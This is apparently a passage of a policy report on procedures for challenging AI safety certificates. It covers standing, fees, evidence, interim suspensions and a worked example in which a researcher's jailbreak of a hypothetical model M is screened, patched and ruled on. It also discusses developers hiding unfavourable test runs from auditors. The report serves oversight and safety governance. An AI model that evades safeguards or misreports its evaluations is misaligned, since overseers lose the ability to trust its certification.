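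The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits who has standing to challenge a reactor licence, and this can exclude people with good evidence. In most reactor cases, the NRC presumes that anyone who lives or regularly spends time within 50 miles of the reactor has standing. An expert who lives 200 miles away usually doesn't, however good their evidence. Judges can admit that expert at their discretion, but only after someone else has established standing and had a contention admitted. These hearings take place before the NRC issues or changes a licence. Once a licence is in force, anyone can ask the NRC to suspend or revoke it, but the NRC doesn't have to hold a hearing.

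The EU AI Act's scientific panel has up to 60 members. The European Commission chooses them for their expertise, and they must be independent of AI developers. These requirements filter out amateurs and commercial rivals, and they give the AI Office a manageable number of well-argued alerts. They also exclude talented jailbreakers without credentials and the developers' own staff, who may know the most about a model. Anyone outside the panel needs a member to take up their concern.

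### Why injury is a poor test for AI safety

Requiring challengers to show an injury has some advantages. The law did not oblige the NRC to follow the courts' approach, but it chose to because it valued the "concrete adverseness" of a party who may be harmed. Someone who lives near a reactor has a strong reason to prepare a case properly and see it through.

This works much less well for model M, because the people a novice might attack can't identify themselves beforehand. Courts and the NRC also reject a "generalized grievance", a complaint that a large class of people share about equally, so there may be no one with standing to challenge a danger to everybody. If the harm were catastrophic, there might be no adequate remedy by the time a victim could file.

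The 50-mile presumption partly solves this problem for reactors. In 2009 companies applying for licences argued that a radioactive release was too unlikely to count as an injury. The NRC disagreed, because the presumption depends on who would be in danger if a release happened, not on how likely one is. Its licensing judges added that when petitioners file, the only estimate of the accident risk is the one in the company's application, so under a probability test petitioners would have to rely on the analysis they want to dispute. An AI challenger would be in the same position with a developer's risk estimate. But a cyberattack can do harm at any distance. Misuse of model M could endanger nearly everyone with a computer, so a test based on who would be in danger would exclude almost nobody.

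A certifier could instead limit challenges to customers who rely on the certificate. A bank that bought model M because of its certificate has a clear interest, and it can afford an expert. But customers bear only part of the harm from a dangerous model, and some would rather keep a useful product than prove it unsafe.

The constitutional standing rule binds federal courts, not agencies or private certifiers, so an AI scheme can let anyone file a challenge. If it does, it should also let anyone appeal to an independent panel within the scheme. Otherwise, a nonprofit that lost would be unable to appeal, as Consumer Watchdog was, while the developer could still go to court.

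The main objection to open standing is that those who can afford to bring challenges will dominate the procedure. Large technology companies are the heaviest users of IPR, and European opponents appear to choose their targets for commercial reasons. According to the EPO, they challenged 8.5% of patents in agriculture and food in 2025 but only 0.5% of digital ones. Companies in some industries may have more to gain from attacking one another's patents, or be more used to doing so. That is a more plausible explanation for the difference than examiners making 17 times as many mistakes about food.

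Requiring challengers to show an injury would probably give wealthy companies more influence, because a commercial stake is often the easiest injury to prove. Samsung can appeal after losing an inter partes review if the patent threatens one of its products, whereas Consumer Watchdog could not appeal. Concern about wealthy challengers is therefore a better reason to help those with little money than to exclude them. The certifier can also limit wealthy challengers' influence by handling cases in order of possible harm, so that a company gains no priority by filing 50 challenges.

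### Six challengers under the four rules

The table shows how each rule would apply to a challenge against model M's certificate. Some answers are uncertain because nobody has used these rules for AI certificates.

| Challenger | Anyone (European patents) | Anyone files, the injured appeal (US patents) | A stake and a supported dispute (US nuclear licences) | Listed experts (EU AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
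| Independent researcher with a reproducible flaw | Yes | Can file, probably can't appeal | Good evidence, but probably no stake | Has to persuade the panel |
| Rival developer | Yes | Can file, and can appeal if it proves concrete harm | Probably not, because lost sales are not a safety interest | Has to persuade the panel |
| Employee of the developer | Yes, in person or through a front | Can file by name, probably can't appeal | Good evidence, but a doubtful stake | Has to persuade the panel |
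| Nonprofit with a documentary case | Yes | Can file, probably can't appeal | Only if it represents someone with a stake | Has to persuade the panel |
| Foreign safety institute | Yes | Doubtful if it is part of a government | Probably no stake | Has to persuade the panel |
| Anonymous filer using AI agents | Only through a named front | No | No | Can only send a tip |

A foreign government institute might be unable to file a challenge under the US patent rule. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that a US federal agency is not a "person" who can petition for inter partes review (IPR), and a court might apply the same reasoning to the UK's AISI. An AI certification scheme should explicitly allow such institutes to file challenges, since AISI has found serious safeguard weaknesses that other testers missed.

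An employee has the most to lose by filing a challenge and may be the only person who knows that the developer left out bad test results. Allowing people to file through a front, as Europe does, would help because a nonprofit or lawyer could file without naming the employee. The certifier should still know who is behind the filing if it has to judge whether that person's account is credible.

Anonymous filers are harder to accommodate because a certifier can't hold them to a confidentiality agreement or stop them from filing the same case again under another pseudonym. But if their AI agents have found an attack, whether it works doesn't depend on who sent it. The NRC lets people make statements at hearings without becoming parties, and a certifier could treat anonymous evidence similarly. It would rerun the attack and open a review itself if the result was serious, but the sender would have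 no right to see confidential material, reply to the developer or appeal.

The best approach for AI would probably combine Europe's open standing with the NRC's requirement for a specific and supported dispute. It would admit the five challengers who can identify themselves, if they had evidence, and turn away someone who merely disliked the developer. The scientific panel could remain as another route for experts who see a danger before they can prove it.

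### Fees, deadlines and repeated challenges

Challengers should tell the certifier who is paying them, whether anyone asked them to run the test, and whether they have invested in or bet against the developer or a competitor. In US patent reviews, disclosing the real party in interest also helps the office enforce estoppel, which limits repeated challenges, because the office needs to know which companies are bound. European opposition has no equivalent limit, so it can allow anonymous backers. An AI scheme that limits repeated challenges would need the same disclosure as the US reviews. It could keep a small donor's name private but should publish the name of a rival developer or short seller.

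A refundable fee would discourage mass filing at little cost to honest challengers. Suppose the certifier charges $500 and returns it if the filing meets the threshold for a review. A researcher with an 80% chance of meeting the threshold expects to lose $100. Someone who submits 1,000 machine-written filings, only 10 of which meet the threshold, loses $495,000. The refund should not depend on winning the case, because a challenger can raise a reasonable doubt that turns out to be wrong. Some people can't spare $500 even temporarily, so the certifier could waive the fee for one pending challenge per person. No affordable fee would deter a rival that expected to make $10 million from a delay, so penalties for abuse are still necessary.

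Filing deadlines make sense only for objections based on facts that the challenger could have known before the deadline. The NRC's new rules allow 60, 45 or 30 days to request a hearing, depending on how complex the application is. A certifier could similarly accept objections to the test design for 90 days after it publishes its report. But no deadline can sensibly apply to an attack that someone invents after those 90 days. Allegations of misreported evidence should have no deadline either, since a developer could otherwise escape a challenge by hiding the misreporting until the deadline passed.

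The NRC's judges learned that when a filing period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. In 1982 B. Paul Cotter, the chief judge of the licensing board panel, complained that most arguments over contentions arose because petitioners had to file before the agency's staff had evaluated the application. He wanted the deadline moved closer to the staff's safety report. The NRC kept the early deadline to bring out disputes sooner, but it lets people file later contentions based on new and materially different information. An AI certifier should adopt that exception, so that a researcher can object to the test after 90 days if a secret document becomes public.

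A rule against raising the same grounds again should bind the earlier challenger and its funders, but not other parties with better evidence. Patent owners have a stronger claim to a final answer than AI developers do. The patent office's 2025 proposal in the Federal Register quotes a Senate report's statement that "at some point the patent should be final", because investors need to rely on it for years. An AI model's safety certificate may last only months.

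The certifier would also need a way to decide whether a reworded jailbreak is new. It could ask the developer to block the first attack, then test the second against the fix. If the fix stops both without blocking many harmless requests, the two attacks probably exploit the same weakness, and the certifier can treat them as one ground for challenge. If the second attack still works, the challenger has raised an issue that the earlier case did not settle.

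### How much evidence is enough?

The evidence threshold should be lower when more is at stake. Suppose a full review costs $300,000 and would find any error. If leaving a wrong certificate in force for a dangerous model would cause $10 million of harm on average, the review is worth opening whenever the chance of an error exceeds 3%. For a customer-service chatbot, where the harm would be $500,000, the chance would have to exceed 60%. IPR's single standard of a "reasonable likelihood" of winning would be too strict for the dangerous model and possibly too lenient for the chatbot.

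What challengers have to submit should depend on why they think the certificate is wrong, because each kind of error leaves different evidence.

| Alleged problem | What to submit | Deadline | Access the challenger needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attack | An attack on the certified version that the certifier can rerun, with its success rate | None while the certificate is in force | The model and the exact wording of the certificate |
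| Changed model or use | Evidence of the change and a reason to think it affects the claim | None while the certificate is in force | The conditions on which the certificate depends |
| Unsound test | A specific flaw in the test and an expert's explanation of why it matters | 90 days after the report, or later with new information | The test design |
| Misreported evidence | A document or witness account that the certifier can check | None | Developer's internal records, through a neutral expert |

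New attacks are the easiest to check. If a challenger reports that an attack works one time in ten, the certifier can try it 30 times. An attack with that success rate has about a 96% chance of working at least once (1 − 0.9^30), so 30 failures would be good evidence that the challenger overstated the rate or that the certifier's setup differed from the challenger's. The certifier should let the challenger correct the setup before rejecting the filing.

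Misreported evidence is the hardest ground for a challenger to support, and a strict threshold would protect the developers with the most to hide. The NRC raised its threshold to stop "fishing expeditions", in which petitioners without any facts hoped to find some by questioning the company. It could reasonably expect petitioners to cite specific passages because it publishes the applications. Someone challenging an AI certificate may have no passage to cite, so one credible email about missing test runs should be enough for the certifier to inspect the records, but not to withdraw the certificate.

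### Access to the evidence

Outsiders can't see a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the developer's internal tests or the full safety file. Some of this information should stay secret because it could help attackers or competitors. The certifier can publish a summary, let challengers' experts inspect the material under supervision, or give it to a neutral expert who answers questions about it.

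Suppose the certifier tested model M with 20 capture-the-flag exercises. A public summary might give the number of exercises, the types of skill they cover and M's score. This summary would be enough for a challenger who has a new attack, and might be enough for a challenger to notice that no exercise covers a common kind of break-in. But if 15 of the 20 exercises were nearly identical, the summary would not show it. An expert who spent two days with the exercises on the certifier's premises could discover this without taking a copy away.

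Even supervised access might not reveal missing results, because the certifier's file may contain only what the developer sent. A neutral expert could ask the developer for its computing logs and find, for example, that it ran the tests 60 times but reported only 20 runs. This method also exposes the fewest secrets. But the expert may miss a lead that the challenger would have recognised, and the challenger can't check the expert's answer. Challengers should therefore be able to submit follow-up questions, and the expert should explain any refusal to answer.

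Brundage and colleagues propose these kinds of controlled access for auditors rather than challengers. Only part of the audit team might see particularly sensitive information, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system might summarise it. The public would get summaries or redacted reports, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full versions.

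Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) also indicate how useful a certifier's file would be to a challenger. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides, so supervised access to the file could expose a bad choice of exercises but would seldom expose a false record. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements, so the file should contain more that a challenger could check. Only AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

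A challenge procedure can't provide more certainty than the available methods allow. If a neutral expert with AAL-2 access finds no missing test runs, the developer may still have hidden some. But the expert can concentrate on one allegation, whereas an ordinary audit has to cover a whole company. A sensible rule would give the expert more access than the original certifier had whenever a challenger presents credible evidence of misreporting, because otherwise the expert might just read the same incomplete file the certifier did.

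Rival developers should have to send an independent expert or rely on the neutral expert, to protect trade secrets. Small nonprofits would often have to do the same because they have nobody on staff qualified to spend two days examining cyber exercises.

### The case for a public challenger

Open standing, low fees and good access don't give anyone a reason to file a challenge. A researcher may earn more from a bug bounty, an employee may not want to risk their job, and rival developers may avoid challenging one another for fear of retaliation. The low opposition rate for digital patents in Europe shows that an open procedure can go largely unused.

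A public challenger would be an office with its own budget and technical staff, whose job is to contest doubtful certificates. California's Public Advocates Office plays a similar role for utility customers, arguing on their behalf when companies ask to raise rates. Each household would save too little to justify hiring an expert, although millions of households together have a lot at stake. The problem is worse in AI safety, because most of the people a dangerous model might harm don't know they are at risk.

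For AI, the office could follow up anonymous tips, take over sound cases from challengers who drop out, and help employees present evidence safely. It could also examine certificates that no one had challenged, starting with those for the most dangerous models. A law could let it appeal to the courts on the public's behalf, though in the United States, Congress would have to draft that power carefully because the Constitution requires those who bring cases in federal court to show an injury.

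Suppose that examining a certificate costs $300,000 to $600,000, about the same as the original audit. An annual budget of $3 million would then pay for five to ten examinations. If developers obtained 50 certificates a year, a levy of $60,000 on each would cover that budget and add 10% to 20% to the price of the audit. A levy is better than voluntary contributions because a developer could threaten to stop contributing after losing a case.

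A public office that brings challenges might pursue poor cases to justify its budget, or avoid strong ones against a company the government favours. It would also compete with certifiers and developers for a small number of experts. Giving its head a fixed term and publishing its reasons for declining serious complaints would reduce these problems but not remove them.

The office should therefore never be the only route for a challenge. If outsiders had to persuade it before anyone examined their evidence, they would be no better off than the Midas Project was when it needed California's Attorney General to act. A researcher the office turns away should still be able to file the same attack directly with the certifier.

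## What should happen to a model while a challenge is decided, and after?

When a researcher files a working attack on a model, somebody has to decide whether people can keep using the model until the case is over. A restriction that applies in the meantime is called an interim measure. Without one, a dangerous flaw may cause harm before anyone rules on it. But if every filing takes a model offline, a company can block a competitor's model just by paying the fee to file a challenge.

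A private certifier can only suspend its certificate. M goes offline only if a law or contract requires a valid certificate to use it, as the examples below assume.

### Three defaults

A challenged US patent stays in force until the challenger wins, and the FDA may not delay approving a generic drug because of a petition unless public health requires it. But if a losing bidder for a federal contract protests to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) soon enough, the agency must normally stop work on the contract until GAO decides. The Congressional Research Service's *GAO Bid Protests* explains that the agency can override this stay if circumstances are urgent and compelling, or if continuing is in the country's best interests. In a case on FindLaw, the General Services Administration overrode a stay after only a few weeks.

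Automatic stays are tolerable in government purchasing because decisions come quickly and only a company with a direct economic interest in the contract may protest. GAO (2025) received 1,688 cases in fiscal 2025 and decided every protest within 100 days. It upheld 14% of the protests it decided on the merits, but protesters got some relief in 52% of cases, since agencies often corrected the problem before GAO ruled.

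A protest about military satellite terminals shows the danger of leaving an approval in force. The Air Force told bidders that their terminals had to be certified when they submitted their bids, then chose iGov Technologies, whose terminal was not certified. A rival, ATP Gov, protested too late to get an automatic stay, so iGov kept working. GAO upheld the protest in December 2024 and recommended that the Air Force re-evaluate the bids or ask for new ones. The Air Force refused, because changing supplier would by then have been slow and expensive. GAO, whose recommendations are not binding, concluded that ATP had "no effective relief". A researcher who won a case against model M after a year could be in the same position if thousands of businesses had by then built M into their products.

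A third option is to suspend a model only after a quick first screening. As an invented example, suppose outsiders challenge the certificates of 100 models, and 10 of the challenges are sound. The screening passes 9 of the 10 sound challenges and 9 of the 90 unsound ones. Each case takes 19 days, the length of time Fable 5 was offline. A model-day is one day of one model's use.

| Default | Model-days offline | Offline because of unsound challenges | Model-days of flawed models in use |
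|---|---|---|---|
| Approval stands until the decision | 0 | 0 | 190 |
| Suspension on filing | 1,900 | 1,710 | 0 |
| Suspension after screening | 342 | 171 | 19 |

Screening prevents 90% of the unjustified suspensions but misses one sound challenge. The screen is instant in the table, but if it took three days, the nine flawed models it caught would stay in use for another 27 model-days in total. Suspension on filing, however, would probably attract more challenges from rivals. Another 100 unsound challenges would add 1,900 model-days offline with suspension on filing, but only 190 with a screen.

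One very serious case can still reverse the ranking. Suspending models when a challenge is filed keeps them offline for 1,558 more model-days than suspending them after screening, and its only benefit is to stop the one flawed model that the screen missed. If a day offline costs developers and customers $1 million, the extra suspensions cost about $1.56 billion. That is far too much to prevent a leak of some customer records, but it would be worth paying to prevent a $10 billion cyberattack.

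### Matching the measure to the danger

The certifier can do better than any fixed default by comparing the harm a measure is expected to prevent each day with its cost. A measure is worth imposing if

p × e × h > c

Here p is the chance that the challenge is sound, h is the daily harm if the flaw is real, e is the share of that harm the measure would prevent, and c is the daily loss the measure causes. h includes only harm that a later decision couldn't undo, such as the release of a pathogen. It excludes a faulty model's refusal of a loan if the bank can approve the loan later.

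If a model runs only on the developer's servers, taking it offline prevents nearly all the harm, so e is about 1. With c at $1 million, the invented figures give three thresholds.

| Stage | Chance that the challenge is sound | Suspend if the daily harm would exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Filed, not yet screened | 10% | $10 million |
| Passed the screen | 50% | $2 million |
| Failed the screen | 1.2% | $82 million |

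If a flaw would do $20 million of harm a day, the certifier should suspend the model on filing and restore it if the challenge fails the screen. At $5 million a day, it should wait for the screen. Challengers would have a reason to describe every flaw as catastrophic, so the certifier should estimate h when it issues the certificate and change the estimate only in response to evidence. A developer that keeps usage records could help by checking whether anyone had already used the attack. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, for example, says the company keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

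Partial measures are often better than a full suspension because they lower c much more than e. The developer might block one kind of request, or accept such requests only from customers whose identity it has checked. Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order could cover particular users, purposes or means of access, or apply only while a specified safeguard is missing. The June order against Anthropic restricted access by nationality, which had little to do with who could misuse the jailbreak.

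### When the model changes before the decision

An inter partes review of a patent takes about 18 months from the petition. In autumn 2026 Google released four models in seven weeks, and Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, described Google's pace as still accelerating. At that rate, a company would release about 45 models during one patent review. Larger models can take longer. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Google's flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, due in June, had not appeared by September. Customers keep using old versions after a new one comes out, so a late decision can still protect some of them.

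If the developer patches the flaw, the certifier can lift the interim measure once the patched version passes a retest. If the challenge concerned only a new attack that the patch blocks, it may need no further ruling. But if the challenger alleges that the original test was unsound or that the developer hid results, the certifier should still decide the case, because the same problem may affect other certificates. Closing it would also let developers avoid unfavourable decisions by releasing a new version before the ruling.

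The problem depends partly on what the certificate covers. A certificate for a single version contains a clear claim that a challenger can test. But if the developer updated M every two weeks and each audit cost $300,000, a year's certificates would cost $7.8 million. A certificate for a safeguard, such as a classifier that protects several models, could last longer, and one sound challenge would correct it for all of them. However, the danger also depends on what each model could do without the classifier. A certificate for the developer's process, as under ISO/IEC 42001, could remain valid through many updates but would be harder to challenge with a jailbreak.

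Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. They would combine periodic audits of slow-changing matters, such as governance, with automatic monitoring, and add extra reviews after a major release or serious incident. For challenges, the most practical certificate would probably name a model version and list the safeguards and update process it relies on. A successful challenge to a shared safeguard would then trigger a review of every certificate that lists it.

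The EU's cybersecurity certification scheme, EUCC, already allows urgent fixes to certified products such as smart cards and payment terminals. Under its rules, published on EUR-Lex (2025), each certificate names the product's version but can also cover the maker's process for issuing patches. If a patch fixes a confirmed critical vulnerability, the maker can release it immediately but must send it to the testing laboratory within five working days.

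EUCC also separates minor changes, which need only a maintenance report, from major ones, which need a new evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (European Commission, 2025) defines a major change as one that may weaken the assurance a certificate gives. Its examples include a fix for an exploitable vulnerability. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one. The same caution makes sense for AI, because a classifier that blocks one jailbreak may let another through.

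### Models that nobody can recall

An interim measure may achieve very little once a developer has published a model's weights. Attackers who lose access to the developer's service can download a copy of the model, so e is close to zero, but honest customers still lose the service.

The FRONTIER Act would extend an emergency order to modified versions of a model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It would apparently not cover a stranger who had downloaded the weights earlier and worked alone.

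Challenges to open-weight models therefore need to come before release. Before publishing the weights, the developer could offer the model on its own servers for 60 days and let selected testers retrain it to remove the safeguards. The certificate should state what the model can do without safeguards, since users can remove them. Challenges after release should not replace this testing, but a successful one would still be useful because hosting companies could stop offering the model and likely targets could prepare.

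### What a decision can change

Revoking a certificate over one narrow flaw would often be excessive. Anthropic argued in June that recalling models for narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The decision-maker also needs milder options.

| Outcome | When it fits | Example for model M |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld | The evidence does not contradict the claim | The attack gives novices no more help than a web search |
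| Narrowed | The claim holds only in some settings | The certificate covers chat but no longer covers agents that run commands |
| Made conditional | An extra safeguard makes the claim true | The developer must keep a new classifier switched on |
| Suspended | The flaw is serious but the developer can fix it | The certificate has no effect until a patch passes a retest |
| Revoked | The developer can't fix the flaw, or misled the certifier | The developer left out its worst test results |
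| Referred back | The test was unsound and the true answer is unknown | New assessors choose harder exercises and repeat the test |

EUCC offers most of these options. After a review, the certifier can confirm the certificate, withdraw it, or replace it with one that has a different scope. It must withdraw the certificate if a vulnerability breaks the product's security claims and the maker can't fix it. A suspension can last up to 42 days, or a year in total if the national authority agrees to extend it. AI certificates need a similar limit, because a suspension with no end date would in effect revoke the certificate without anyone deciding to. A referral back should also have a deadline, and different assessors should handle it.

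### Who decides, and what they publish

The certifier can act within a day, but it would be judging its own work, and the developer pays it. A regulator can order a model offline, which a certifier can't. Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of only $15 million, and that political appointees could use such a power for reasons other than safety. Courts are more independent, but judges would need technical help and usually work slowly.

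A sensible division would have an independent panel rule on the certificate, a regulator decide whether to order a model offline, and the courts decide whether either decision was legal. The panel should have its own testers. One member could decide on the interim measure and three others could decide the case, similar to the separate panels in patent review.

The FRONTIER Act has some good rules for the regulator. The Commerce Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to answer a request to lift it within 14 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary another 30 to decide. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary would have to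 justify the order at that hearing. This process would also be the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so they could not use export controls for that purpose.

Its main weakness is that the Secretary would both issue the order and judge the hearing. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A model could therefore be offline for up to 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was, before a judge could consider whether the evidence was adequate.

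Whoever decides a challenge has to explain the result without publishing a working attack. Under EUCC, the maker must restrict access to details of how to exploit a vulnerability, and the certifier leaves those details out when it informs the national authority. If the certifier suspends a certificate, the maker must tell customers and the public why, except for anything that would create a security risk. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to describe and justify each redaction in a published order. For model M, the panel could publish the version, the type of attack, its success rate and the reasons for the decision. It would keep the prompt and the transcript in a closed annex, which an appeal panel could read.

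The developer and the challenger should both be able to appeal to a new panel. The first decision should normally stay in force during the appeal, or a developer could keep a dangerous model certified just by appealing. If the challenger appeals, the new panel should be able to impose its own interim measure. New attacks should go into a new challenge, so that the appeal doesn't become a second investigation.

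### A challenge to model M, from filing to decision

Suppose a certifier has written that version 3 of model M "does not give novices meaningful help with cyberattacks", and a researcher then finds a jailbreak in the model. The case, its figures and its deadlines are invented.

| Deadline | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Filing | The researcher submits the attack through a secure channel, says it works about one time in three, and names her funder |
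| Day 1 | Check for completeness | The panel accepts the filing and sends the attack to the developer |
| Day 3 | Screening | The panel's testers run the attack 30 times on version 3, and it works 11 times. It gets much less from weaker models |
| Day 4 | Interim measure | One panel member hears the developer, then restricts requests to write exploits to verified customers |
| Day 10 | Developer's reply | The developer argues that the same instructions are on the web, and submits a patched version 3.1 |
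| Day 17 | Retest | The attack fails 300 times on version 3.1, and so do the researcher's variations |
| Day 24 | Evidence closes | The panel finishes a small trial with novices, and both sides comment on it |
| Day 30 | Decision | Three other panel members rule and publish their reasons |
| Day 44 | Deadline for appeals | Either side can ask for a new panel |
| Day 74 | Appeal decision | The new panel rules |

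When the certifier issued the certificate, it estimated that a real flaw would do $1 million of harm a day. Taking M offline would also cost $1 million a day, so a full suspension isn't justified even after the attack passes the screen and p reaches 50%. Restricting exploit requests costs $100,000 a day and prevents 90% of the harm. On filing, when p is 10%, the restriction would prevent an expected $90,000 of harm a day, slightly less than it costs. After screening, it would prevent an expected $450,000 a day. The restriction therefore applies from day 4 until version 3.1 passes its retest on day 17, at a total cost of $1.3 million. Taking M offline from filing until the retest would have cost $17 million.

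The panel still has to answer the developer's argument about the web. It gives ten novices a web search and another ten the jailbroken version 3, and asks them all to break into a test network. One person using web search succeeds, compared with seven using version 3. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. A trial this small would miss a modest effect, so finding no gap would have been much weaker evidence that M was safe.

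On day 30 the panel revokes the certificate for version 3. Because the attack was new, the panel finds no error by the certifier and imposes no penalty. Version 3.1 gets a certificate on condition that the developer keeps the new safeguard switched on and reports any further break within two days. The developer must tell customers who still use version 3 to upgrade. If the developer appeals, version 3 stays uncertified until the new panel rules.
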